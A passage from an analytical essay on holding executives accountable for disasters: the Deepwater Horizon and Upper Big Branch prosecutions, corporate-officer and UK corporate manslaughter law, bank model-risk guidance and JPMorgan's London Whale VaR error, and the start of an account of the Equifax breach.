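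The charges then failed one set at a time. Eleven counts were for seaman's manslaughter, an offence that Congress created in 1838 in response to repeated steamboat explosions. It requires only ordinary negligence, and it covers any "captain, engineer, pilot, or other person employed on any steamboat or vessel". Both sides agreed that the floating rig was a vessel. The government argued that "other person" included anyone who worked on it. Judge Higginbotham, writing for the appeals court, answered that captains, engineers and pilots all operate the vessel itself, and that one of the government's alternative readings would cover a nanny employed on board. Kaluza and Vidrine ran the well, not the vessel, so in March 2015 the court upheld the dismissal of all 11 counts.

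Another 11 counts, for involuntary manslaughter, required proof of gross negligence. Prosecutors dropped them that December after deciding that the evidence did not meet this standard, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case* (2016). Each man then faced one misdemeanour pollution charge. Vidrine pleaded guilty and testified against Kaluza. His plea deal called for 10 months' probation, 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution.

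Kaluza went to trial in February 2016. His lawyer told the jury that Kaluza was on the rig only temporarily and had left decisions to more experienced people, and blamed BP and the rig's owner for years of postponed maintenance. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours, as *Jury Returns Not Guilty Verdict in BP Spill Case* (2016) recounts. Nobody can know which argument persuaded the jury. The managerial explanation had not led to any manager being tried over the deaths, but Kaluza's lawyer used it to defend a supervisor.

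Prosecutors did charge one senior executive, David Rainey, but with misleading Congress about the size of the spill. BP had publicly estimated 5,000 barrels a day, and scientists later put the flow at more than 60,000. BP admitted obstructing Congress through a senior executive who manipulated the estimates, but a jury acquitted Rainey of downplaying the estimates, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of Clean Water Act Charge* (2016).

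The law on seaman's manslaughter also requires much more proof against executives than against crews. When a corporation owns or charters a ship, an executive is guilty only if he controlled its operation and "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the neglect that killed someone. A captain can go to prison for ordinary negligence. Jerry Boylan, whose dive boat burned off California in 2019, killing 34 people, had never trained his crew to fight a fire and had posted no night patrol. He was sentenced to four years in prison. Upholding his conviction in *USA v. Boylan*, appeal judges Owens and Koh (2026) agreed that ordinary negligence is enough. Owens pointed to a captain's special duty to people who can't save themselves. That duty is a good reason to be strict with captains, but it is less clear why Congress should require so much more proof against the executive who decides how many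 crew members the company will pay for.

### What the mine's chief executive knew

Don Blankenship, Massey's chairman and chief executive, managed the company in far more detail than most chief executives do. In 2009 federal inspectors found 549 violations at Upper Big Branch. Many involved poor ventilation and piles of combustible material, both of which contributed to the explosion.

The evidence against Blankenship included daily reports he received listing the violations. From mid-2009, a senior safety official warned him about the risks and told him that the attitude at many Massey mines was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". Employees told him that understaffing was a key reason for the violations. Massey then cut staff at the mine less than two months before the explosion. In *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship*, Judge Wynn (2017) concluded that Blankenship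 would have had to approve the cut, given how closely he supervised staffing.

Other documents show that Blankenship told supervisors to "run coal" and not to build overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. They also show that he had one section reopened although it lacked a lawful airway to carry out used air. When a supervisor objected, Blankenship scolded him for letting the regulators run his mines, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2017). Blankenship also recorded his own conversations. In one, he said the safety official's written warning would be a "terrible" document to have "in discovery" if somebody died. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over its papers.

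Chris Blanchard, who ran the mine, provided evidence of a financial motive when he told the grand jury that Blankenship thought it was cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines than to obey them. But Blankenship's lawyers questioned Blanchard for nearly five days, and he testified that he had not conspired with Blankenship and that the government had threatened to prosecute him unless he spoke to the grand jury. Without the memos and recordings, the case would have depended heavily on his testimony.

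In December 2015 the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards. It acquitted him of the more serious charges of making false statements about Massey's safety record and committing securities fraud. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the most the law allowed. Prosecutors did not charge him with killing anyone, so the jury did not have to decide whether his orders caused the explosion. He later learned that the government had withheld documents it should have given him before trial (Justia, *United States v. Blankenship*, 2021), but the courts let the conviction stand.

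Prosecutors had started with people who ranked below Blankenship. The Justice Department's brief lists three other convictions, and all three men received longer prison terms than he did.

| Defendant | Conviction | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Stover, the mine's security chief | False statements and trying to destroy documents | 36 months |
| May, a superintendent at the mine | Conspiring to thwart inspectors | 21 months |
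| Hughart, president of a Massey division | Conspiring to thwart inspectors and to violate safety standards | 42 months |
| Blankenship, chief executive | Conspiring to violate safety standards | 12 months |

The order follows from the statutes, although it looks backward. Deceiving the federal government is a felony, whereas a first willful violation of a mine safety standard is a misdemeanour, however many miners are at risk. Concealment is also easier to prove than neglect, as the prosecution of Uber's security chief later showed.

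Blankenship and the coal associations that supported his appeal argued that Congress could not have meant to make criminals of people for "budgeting" and "business" decisions about how to divide money between production and safety. Wynn replied that Congress had toughened the law in 1977 precisely because mine operators found it cheaper to pay penalties than to fix their mines. Under his ruling, an executive cannot escape liability by describing repeated violations as the result of "tough decisions", and a managerial decision about money can be part of the crime.

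The Mine Act made this possible because it punishes any "operator" who willfully breaks a safety standard, and defines operators to include any person who "operates, controls, or supervises" a mine.

### Guilty of having had the power

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American law, an executive can be convicted of an offence without proof of what he knew, because he had the power to prevent it and didn't.

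The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an officer whose company had shipped adulterated and misbranded medicines. According to Skadden (2018), the court held that an officer could be guilty "without consciousness of some wrongdoing" if he had a responsible share in the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the court upheld the conviction of the head of a supermarket chain that had stored food in a warehouse with rodents, even though he had delegated the cleaning to others. *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, published by the Food and Drug Law Institute, gives the test from *Park* as whether the officer had the "responsibility and authority" to prevent the violation or promptly correct it. Officers don't have to do what is "objectively impossible".

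Prosecutors rarely used the doctrine for the next thirty years. They revived it in the late 2000s against executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. The executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, although nobody had alleged that they knew of the company's offences.

Petrin (2012) argues for limiting the doctrine in *Circumscribing the "Prosecutor's Ticket to Tag the Elite"* and says the Gulf spill brought it back to public attention. But it did not fit the main charges in either disaster, because it applies to offences, mostly in food, drug and environmental law, for which Congress requires little or no proof of a guilty mind. The Mine Act requires willfulness, the shipping law requires an executive to have acted "knowingly and willfully", and involuntary manslaughter requires gross negligence by the defendant himself. Wynn quoted *Park* only for its warning that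 executives who face no personal risk will treat fines as a "license fee" for breaking the law.

The pollution charge was an exception because the Clean Water Act expressly covers responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors used the charge only against the two men on the rig, but they might have tried it against a BP executive on shore. They would still have had to prove negligence, and the offence was a misdemeanour that carried at most a year in prison.

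### Britain's senior management test

Britain changed its law so that courts could convict a company of manslaughter without first convicting one of its leaders. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, 193 people died, and the prosecution of its owner failed. A company was then guilty of manslaughter only if a specific senior person, usually a director, was guilty too. Directors of big companies are seldom involved directly enough in a death to be guilty of it. Courts convicted eight companies under the old law, all of them small.

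Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management's part in this must be a "substantial element" of the breach. Senior managers are the people who play significant roles in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation. Prosecutors can add together the failings of several managers, even if none of them was grossly negligent alone.

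This offence is directly about management, but the penalty falls on the organisation. Section 18 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* rules out individual liability for the offence, so prosecutors must use other laws to charge managers.

Two parliamentary committees noticed, while the bill was still a draft, that it might let larger firms escape liability. A firm with one factory is liable if bad management there kills a worker, but a firm with ten such factories may not be, because the manager of one may not run a "substantial part" of the business.

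The convictions so far fit that worry. In *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (2022), the legal scholar Victoria Roper counted 29 companies convicted by April 2021. Of these, 86% had a turnover of £10 million or less. Only one, CAV Aerospace, was classed as large, with a turnover of £73 million. More than half of the 29 later went into liquidation or disappeared from the companies register.

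Roper does not mainly blame the senior management test. Prosecutors had charged large organisations, which were five of the 13 defendants they failed to convict. Large organisations can afford better lawyers, and prosecutors can settle for a guilty plea to a health and safety offence, which is easier to prove. Courts have also rarely had to interpret the test, because 20 of the 29 companies pleaded guilty and most were so small that it was clear who ran them. At Cotswold Geotechnical, the first company convicted, the sole director had been on site shortly before an unsupported pit collapsed on a geologist.

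A recent case supports her explanation. In February 2026 an industrial gas supplier went on trial over the deaths of two pest controllers in an alley where nitrogen had leaked from fallen ducting. Lawyers expected it to be the first corporate manslaughter trial of a "very large organisation". On the third day prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charge in exchange for a health and safety plea, and the supplier paid £2.475 million, according to *Double fatality corporate manslaughter trial of a VLO* (2026) by Crown Office Chambers, which represented the supplier. Still, prosecutors may have accepted the plea partly because the manslaughter charge might have failed under the test, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

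Managers of small firms can receive long prison sentences. Two workers at Greenfeeds, an animal feed company, drowned in a tanker of pig feed after the company ignored repeated warnings. The company was fined £2 million. A senior manager was sentenced to 13 years for gross negligence manslaughter and her husband, a director, to 20 months, as Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) reports.

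The same law firm describes another route that Parliament opened in June 2026. A company now also commits an offence if a senior manager commits one while acting within his or her authority. This rule covers more people than the old "directing mind" test. But prosecutors must again prove that one individual is guilty, the difficulty the 2007 Act was meant to remove.

### Does the label matter less than the record?

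The two disasters of April 2010 give some support to the view that whether an executive is prosecuted depends on what the files show he knew, not on whether investigators call the risk technical or managerial. Official investigators reached a managerial explanation for both disasters, so the label can't account for the different results. Massey's files showed that its chief executive received warnings and ordered more production. Prosecutors said the two supervisors on the rig kept the strange readings from the fatal test to themselves, which would mean that nothing connected the test to anyone higher up. The British convictions also fit this view, because the director of a tiny firm often sees the hazard in person.

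Knowledge of a risk does not by itself explain who was held accountable. BP's executives at Texas City had also received warnings, but the process safety standard placed its duties on the company, not on them. Kaluza and Vidrine had seen the readings, but the main charges against them failed over the meaning of "other person" and the standard of negligence. Blankenship's jury acquitted him of the charges about statements to investors after hearing the same evidence of what he knew.

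The claim is therefore about half right. A record of what an executive knew matters a great deal when a law applies to him personally and his state of mind is decisive under it, but without such a law the record may only embarrass him. Two disasters are also weak evidence for any general rule, especially since one involved a chief executive who taped himself.

### The executive who prefers not to know

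If prosecutors can use records to convict executives, executives have a reason to avoid those records. The coal associations raised a similar objection in Blankenship's appeal, arguing that punishing reckless disregard would discourage mine operators from overseeing safety in detail, because an executive who reads daily reports is easier to convict than one who cancels them.

Wynn answered that ignorance of this kind is no defence. The trial judge had told the jury that reckless disregard includes "the closing of the eyes" to a safety standard the defendant should have known about. A mine operator who stops supervising can therefore be as guilty as one who supervises and ignores the results. Weissman (2016) warned in Senate testimony that a proposal to require proof of intent across federal criminal law would remove this protection and shield "willfully blind behavior".

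The answer is legally sound but harder to apply, because prosecutors would have to prove that an executive had reason to look and chose not to, and a careful executive leaves little evidence of that choice. Reports that a more cautious man would have stopped reading helped convict Blankenship. His remark about discovery suggests that he understood too late that written warnings could be used against him.

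From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a director honestly didn't know about a danger or avoided finding out. In 2022 a 14-month-old boy suffocated at an English nursery where staff had restrained him face down to make him sleep. The nursery admitted corporate manslaughter, and one of its workers went to prison for gross negligence manslaughter. Its director pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence on the basis that she did not know about the practice, according to the CPS's *Nursery admits corporate manslaughter over death of toddler suffocated to death*. Nothing suggests that she had avoided finding out, but a director who had done so would want to enter the same plea.

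Under the *Park* doctrine, an officer's liability depends on what he had the power to do, so he gains little by staying ignorant. But the doctrine can also lead to the conviction of a conscientious manager whose staff deceived him. Lawmakers could instead require safety reports to go to a particular executive, who would then find it much harder to claim that nobody had told him.

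## Bank model risk: SR 11-7, the London Whale and the 2026 replacement

In April 2011, American bank regulators asked senior managers to report regularly to the board on the risks of their banks' mathematical models. Nine months later JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the country, approved a faulty model that halved the estimated risk of an enormous bet, which lost about $6.2 billion.

### How a model can lose money

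A bank model turns data into an estimate that somebody uses to make a decision. It might use a borrower's income and debts to estimate her chance of default, or estimate the value of a bond that nobody has traded for a week. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model broadly, as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A method based on expert opinion also counts if it produces a number. A model can be a large computer system or one trader's spreadsheet, and the regulators warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk".

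Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model's output. It has two main causes. The model may contain an error, such as a mistyped formula or a default rate estimated only from boom years. Or people may misuse a sound model. A bank that builds a model from the records of salaried homebuyers and then uses it to lend to property speculators may make bad loans even if the model's arithmetic is correct.

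An error in a model's formula sounds technical, but misusing the model is plainly somebody's decision. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators thought misuse had been the bigger problem. American Banker's *OCC, Fed Set Stricter Guidelines for Risk Modeling* reports that Mark Levonian, a senior OCC official, compared blaming the models to giving up cars because people have accidents in them.

### What regulators asked for in 2011

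The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the 2011 guidance together. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. Both agencies supervise banks, and the OCC is responsible for national banks, including JPMorgan's main one. Announcing the guidance, the OCC (2011) said that model risk "should be treated like other risks", which meant that managers had to control it as they would control bad loans.

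Much of the guidance is about validation, which means checking that a model works as intended for the bank's purpose. Validators examine the model's theory and assumptions, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. They should do much of this before the bank first uses the model, and review the model at least once a year afterwards. If they find significant flaws, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until someone fixes them.

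The guiding principle is "effective challenge", critical review by people who can get a model changed. The regulators thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has poor incentives if her bonus rises with the traders' profits, lacks competence if she can't follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the traders can safely ignore her, however good her analysis is. The regulators also warned that a model's users make poor critics because they rarely question a result that helps them.

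The guidance gives different people different jobs:

- The model's owner, normally in the business unit that uses it, is accountable for its use and performance.
- Risk-control staff arrange independent validation and can restrict a model's use.
- Internal auditors check whether this whole system works, without repeating the validators' job.
- Senior managers set the policies, assign competent staff, ensure effective challenge, fix problems promptly and report to the board.
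- The board is "ultimately responsible" and should make sure the bank isn't taking more model risk than it is willing to accept.

Banks should also keep an inventory of their models that names the people responsible for developing and validating each one. Under this arrangement, a wrong formula is still a technical fault, but the bank's managers have to explain why nobody caught it.

### How much force the guidance had

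SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, and nearly everything in it was something banks "should" do. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced it, refers to "supervisory expectations". Examiners could compare a bank's practices with the guidance and list the shortcomings as matters requiring attention. If the shortcomings were serious enough, regulators could find that the bank was operating in an unsafe or unsound way and issue an order or a fine on that legal basis, rather than for departing from the guidance.

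These expectations applied to the bank, which chose its own model owners and validators. Nothing in SR 11-7 exposed those owners and validators, or the directors, to personal liability. Regulators could fine or ban individual bankers only by proving a case under other laws. British rules also ask banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

### The portfolio behind the losses

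JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. From 2006 it also traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The buyer pays a regular premium to the seller, who covers the buyer's loss if the companies default.

The bank described these trades as a hedge, or protection against losses elsewhere in its business. But it couldn't give investigators documents showing what the portfolio was supposed to protect, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The report draws on nearly 90,000 documents and many recorded phone calls, although four important London employees refused to be interviewed.

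The portfolio's net size grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The trades were so large that rivals nicknamed the trader behind them, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale".

In December 2011 the bank told the Chief Investment Office to cut its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. The simplest way to cut them is to sell risky investments. Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, instead sent Ina Drew, the head of the office, a plan for a $13 billion cut. He expected $7 billion to come from changing models and only $2 billion from shrinking the portfolio.

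### Value at risk, with small numbers

One of those models calculated value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. JPMorgan used one day and 95% confidence, so it expected to lose more than its VaR on about five trading days in every 100. VaR gives little idea of how large the losses on those days could be.

To calculate VaR, the bank looked at how markets had moved on each of the previous 264 trading days, worked out what its current investments would have lost, and averaged the worst 33 results, or one day in eight. With only 16 days, it would average the worst two. If those were losses of $14 million and $10 million, the VaR would be $12 million, and traders with a $9 million limit would have to reduce their positions.

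Suppose a mistake in the model halves every market movement. The two worst losses become $7 million and $5 million, and the VaR falls to $6 million. The portfolio is as risky as before, but the traders appear to be well within their limit and can make the portfolio 50% larger.

JPMorgan's internal task force later found a mistake of this kind in the new model. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved each movement it measured. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, for example, the spreadsheet calculated a movement of 20% (1 ÷ 5) instead of 40% (1 ÷ 2.5).

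The task force thought the spreadsheet error "likely had the effect of muting volatility by a factor of two" (volatility is how much prices move). It could not tell exactly how much the error had lowered the whole portfolio's VaR, partly because the error might not have affected every investment. The new model also differed from the old one in other ways, so the error may explain only part of the fall in reported risk.

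### How the new model won approval

Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who built the model, worked for Martin-Artajo and had never designed a VaR model before. He spent about two months on it and told the Senate investigators that he had felt "rushed".

On 16 January 2012 the Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over its limit for four days, and Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, received the breach notices. The office's chief risk officer told his superior that the most important remedy would be the new model. Martin-Artajo forwarded that message to Hagan and told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

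Risk staff then emailed Dimon and John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, asking them to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They wrote that the new model was expected to cut the office's VaR by 44%. Both men replied, "I approve." Dimon later told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk staff.

JPMorgan's independent validators, the Model Review Group, noticed that Hagan was running the calculation by hand in spreadsheets. They called the process "error prone" and asked for a plan to automate it, but approved the model on 30 January anyway. They set no deadline for the automation and never checked whether it was done. Nobody had automated the process, and Hagan said he never received enough money to build the database he needed, so he spent hours a day entering data himself. The bank normally ran a new model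 beside the old one for several months to compare them. This time the validators did only limited testing against past results and did not compare the two models.

The office's reported VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million. Hagan mouthed "wow" when investigators showed him the size of the drop a year later.

The validators lacked influence more than competence. They had found the weakness that mattered, but they let the model into use before anyone had corrected it. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should have temporarily rejected the model or tightly limited its use. Somebody recommended lowering the office's VaR limit to $70 million to suit the new model, but managers left it at $95 million. Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once". On 6 April the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one.

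JPMorgan had some reason to want a new model. The old one was expected to underestimate the day's loss 12 or 13 times a year, but Hagan said it had not done so once in the previous year, so it may well have been too cautious. That was a reason to test the replacement carefully, especially since the people pressing for it would gain room to trade.

The OCC, which had helped write the guidance nine months earlier, did no better. It asked no questions when JPMorgan sent it copies of emails about the change of model. It concluded only in November 2012, after the losses, that the bank's management of VaR models was weak and "constitutes an unsafe and unsound banking practice".

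### Would the right number have helped?

JPMorgan's critics could easily blame the spreadsheet. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the bank had put part of the blame on "a very common problem". When the bank first announced the losses, experts disagreed about whether VaR had contributed to them, according to *JP Morgan’s ‘London whale’ losses spark VAR debate*.

The spreadsheet alone can't be blamed, because JPMorgan had other measures of the same portfolio and its managers disregarded those too. The Chief Investment Office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. One limit capped how much the office would lose if the cost of credit insurance rose slightly. By mid-April the office had exceeded that limit by more than 1,000%, and nobody had made the traders sell.

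Another measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a very bad year. In early March the bank's central modelling team put the figure at $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage". The portfolio eventually lost $6.2 billion. The estimate was so close partly by luck, because it described an extreme year and was not a forecast, but the warning came before the traders' largest purchases, which they made in the second half of March.

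Managers who dismissed all this would probably have found a way around a correct VaR too, as they had in January when they raised the limit. Dimon told Congress that the new model "allowed them to take more risk and it contributed to what happened". That seems right, but the model contributed only because managers had decided to approve it in a hurry, leave the limit unchanged and distrust any high figure.

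### Who paid for the losses

Drew left the bank in May 2012 after about thirty years. The bank dismissed or parted with the London managers and recovered about two years' pay from each of three: Iksil, Martin-Artajo and Achilles Macris, who ran the London office. Drew volunteered to give up a similar amount. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million, after the internal task force found him partly responsible. Douglas Braunstein, the bank's chief financial officer, stepped down in October 2012 but stayed on as a vice chairman. Senior people lost more at the bank than at BP after Texas City, but mostly because their employer chose to punish them.

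In 2013 American prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and a junior trader, Julien Grout, over the prices the traders had put on their investments, not over the risk model. A spreadsheet Grout kept showed that the portfolio had lost $593 million by 16 March at the usual midpoint prices, but the office had reported a loss of $161 million. Neither man stood trial. Both were in Europe, and a Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017, saying they could no longer rely on the testimony of Iksil, who had agreed to cooperate and was never charged.

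Nobody faced criminal charges for building the faulty model, approving it or leaving the limit unchanged. Prosecutors focused on concealment, as they did in the case of Massey's coal mine. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Macris £792,900 in 2016 for failing to be open with it.

The bank paid far more. In January 2013 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered it to fix its controls, including those on its models. That September it agreed to pay about $920 million in total to the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Financial Conduct Authority. It paid another American regulator $100 million in October. The orders and fines applied to the bank, as did the expectations in SR 11-7.

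JPMorgan also disputed that it should have told investors about the new model sooner. It had not mentioned the change when it announced its results in April 2012. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure* reports that the bank later told the SEC it had no change to disclose, because it had gone back to the old model by the time it filed its quarterly report in May. That argument doesn't help investors who bought shares between the April announcement and the May filing.

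### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, and the OCC published the same text as Bulletin 2026-13.

The new guidance covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Hagan's model would probably still count because VaR rests on statistical theory, even though the model's error was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complicated models.

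The 2026 guidance also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This changes the law less than it seems to, because under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners were already not supposed to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. A footnote also preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from managing model risk badly. The OCC could therefore still reach the conclusion it reached about JPMorgan in 2012. But an examiner would find it harder to insist on a repair before anything had gone wrong, because she would have to argue that leaving the flaw unrepaired was itself unsafe.

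The passages on governance changed more.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible; keeps model risk within its tolerance | Not mentioned |
| Senior management | Ensures effective challenge, fixes problems, reports to the board | Not mentioned |
| Model owner | Accountable for the model's use and performance | No such role; the bank decides who is responsible for each activity |
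| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Significant flaws found in validation | No use, or very tight constraints, until fixed | Correction may be warranted |
| Use before validation | When a lack of data or another limitation prevents validation, with other controls | Also in cases such as "an urgent business need", with added care and controls |
| Internal audit | Assesses the whole system | Same role, in banks that use auditors for this |

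The 2026 guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge almost intact. Reviewers still need expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed. In 2011 the regulators also recognised that this standing comes partly from "commitment and support from higher levels of management", and they made senior managers responsible for ensuring it. The new guidance calls for "well-defined accountability" but doesn't assign any of it to people at the top of the bank. JPMorgan's validators had the expertise to see the problem, but they needed somebody senior to back them when the traders were impatient.

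The exception for an urgent business need is also worrying. The regulators suggest sensible precautions, such as limiting the model's use and watching it more closely. But the London traders would have called their need urgent in January 2012, because they were over their limit.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces things like text and computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators excluded these systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine learning model that estimates whether a borrower will default. But if the bank uses an AI agent to negotiate with the same borrower about late payments, it must work out suitable controls from its own general practices.

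A new and poorly understood system usually needs more checking, so novelty is a strange reason for giving banks less guidance. A better argument for the exclusion is that validators test a traditional model by comparing its numbers with what later happened, and a conversation with a customer doesn't produce a number to compare. Even SR 11-7 covered only methods with quantitative output, so a chatbot that writes letters might have fallen outside it too. But in SR 11-7 the regulators also said that banks should put methods without quantitative output through "a rigorous control process", and the 2026 footnote is vaguer.

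The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", particularly on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to collect comments before deciding what to do, and the requests place no duty on banks.

### When controls become paperwork

The agencies cited "industry feedback" as one reason for replacing SR 11-7. Bankers' main complaint was that model risk management had become an exercise in producing documents. A bank had to list its models, document how each one worked, validate them, record every exception and then have auditors check the records. The 2011 guidance allowed small banks to do less, but it had 21 pages of things that banks should do, and a cautious compliance officer could easily treat every one as compulsory. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the guidance did not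 require community banks to validate their models every year.

Besides adding cost, completing files may leave staff less time to think about whether a model is any good, and a complete file can reassure managers who haven't read it. In 2012, for example, JPMorgan had a review group, an action plan, risk limits and daily reports, and its chief executive received a notice when the bank went over its VaR limit. The response was a two-word email raising the limit. The action plan served much the same purpose as the form at Texas City on which a supervisor recorded alarm tests that nobody had finished.

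Keeping written records can also lead people to have the real discussion elsewhere. In March 2012 Hagan emailed colleagues a proposal to sort the portfolio's trades into whichever categories would give the lowest capital requirement. He regarded this as a mathematical problem, and the rules did leave banks some choice. Two colleagues phoned to warn him about putting such things in writing. One, Anil Bangia, said in a call the bank recorded, "I think what I would do is not put these things in email."

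The documents still had some use. Because the bank required an independent review, the validators recorded that the spreadsheet process was error prone. An examiner who read their report in February 2012 could have asked whether the automation was finished, and the answer would have exposed the problem before the worst trades. The argument for the older approach is that it gave examiners a list of such questions to ask while there was still time. That argument is weaker because the OCC had the guidance and the emails in 2012 and didn't ask these questions.

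The 2026 guidance relaxed both the requirement to review models annually and the requirement to keep a seriously flawed model out of use until it was fixed. Annual reviews produced a great deal of the paperwork, so the regulators could have answered much of the complaint by exempting minor models from them. They could still have kept the rule against using seriously flawed models, which might have stopped Hagan's model.

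## Cybersecurity: Equifax and the SEC disclosure rules

Since December 2023, the SEC has required publicly traded companies to tell investors about serious breaches and describe who manages cybersecurity risk. Unlike the bank regulators, who told banks how to check their models, it does not tell companies how to secure their systems. The 2017 theft of data from Equifax is a good test of how much such a disclosure rule can do.

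### One forwarded email

Equifax is one of America's three big credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and sell reports on them to lenders. Between May and July 2017, hackers copied the personal details of about 147 million people, including Social Security numbers and dates of birth. They got in through a website where consumers could dispute mistakes in their credit files. The site ran on Apache Struts, a free software package with a flaw that its makers had already released a fix for.

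Richard Smith, who had just retired as chief executive, gave Congress a mainly technical account that October. On 8 March the Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax to install the fix, and Equifax forwarded the warning to its security staff the next day, according to a timeline in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Company policy required them to find and repair the flaw within 48 hours. They searched the network twice and found nothing, according to SC Magazine's *Equifax twice missed finding Apache Struts vulnerability allowing breach to happen*.

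Smith told a House subcommittee that there had been a "human error", the failure to install the fix, and a "technological error", a scanner that missed the flaw (Krebs on Security, 2017). He attributed the human error to one person who had not alerted the right teams, according to eWeek. In *Prepared Testimony of Richard F Smith*, Smith (2017) accepted blame on the company's behalf, writing "We did not live up to that responsibility", but he explained the breach as the failure of one employee and one tool. He had not answered the written questions members sent him after the hearing when the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Oversight of the Equifax Data Breach* (2017) went to print.

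### The reporting lines behind it

In December 2018 the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee published a managerial account of the Equifax breach. They concluded that the company could have prevented it and spent much of their report on who had authority over what.

Equifax's chief security officer, Susan Mauldin, reported to the company's top lawyer, while the chief information officer, David Webb, ran its computer systems. The split dated from about 2005, when the two people then in those jobs couldn't get along, and Equifax kept it after both had left. Security staff could order a repair, but Webb's staff had to make it, and Smith was the lowest-ranking executive with authority over both groups. The committee's staff also blamed Smith's strategy of buying other companies, which had left Equifax with a tangle of old systems. The disputes website was part of one that originated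 in the 1970s.

Equifax also owned a device that should have spotted the stolen data leaving. The committee found that the device could not read the website's encrypted traffic for 19 months because nobody had renewed a digital certificate. When staff renewed it on 29 July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once.

In 2019, the Senate subcommittee that had investigated the London Whale reported that Equifax had emailed the warning about Struts to more than 400 people, but not to the developer who knew the website used it. His manager was on the mailing list and did not pass the warning along. An internal audit in 2015 had already found a backlog of more than 8,500 unrepaired flaws, and Equifax never did a follow-up audit.

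The two errors Smith cited did happen, so the accounts don't conflict on the facts. But a company that holds data on more than half of American adults shouldn't depend on one person forwarding an email, and managers are responsible for deciding whether it does.

The committee's point about reporting lines is weaker than it first appears, because many security specialists want the head of security to be independent of the head of computing, just as a bank wants its model validators to be independent of its traders. Mauldin had that independence, but she seems to have lacked the standing to make the computing staff act. JPMorgan's validators had the same problem. Equifax later had its new security chief report to the chief executive.

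### What Equifax and its people paid

Mauldin and Webb retired on 15 September 2017, eight days after Equifax announced the breach. Smith retired on 26 September, giving up his bonus for that year but keeping the pension and shares he had already earned. On 2 October, the day before Smith's hearing, Equifax fired Graeme Payne, a senior vice president in Webb's department, for failing to forward the warning. Payne told the Oversight Committee's staff that it made no sense to expect someone at his level to pass every such alert down three or four layers of the company. Equifax had dismissed someone below the executives who retired, much as BP had begun by dismissing refinery workers.

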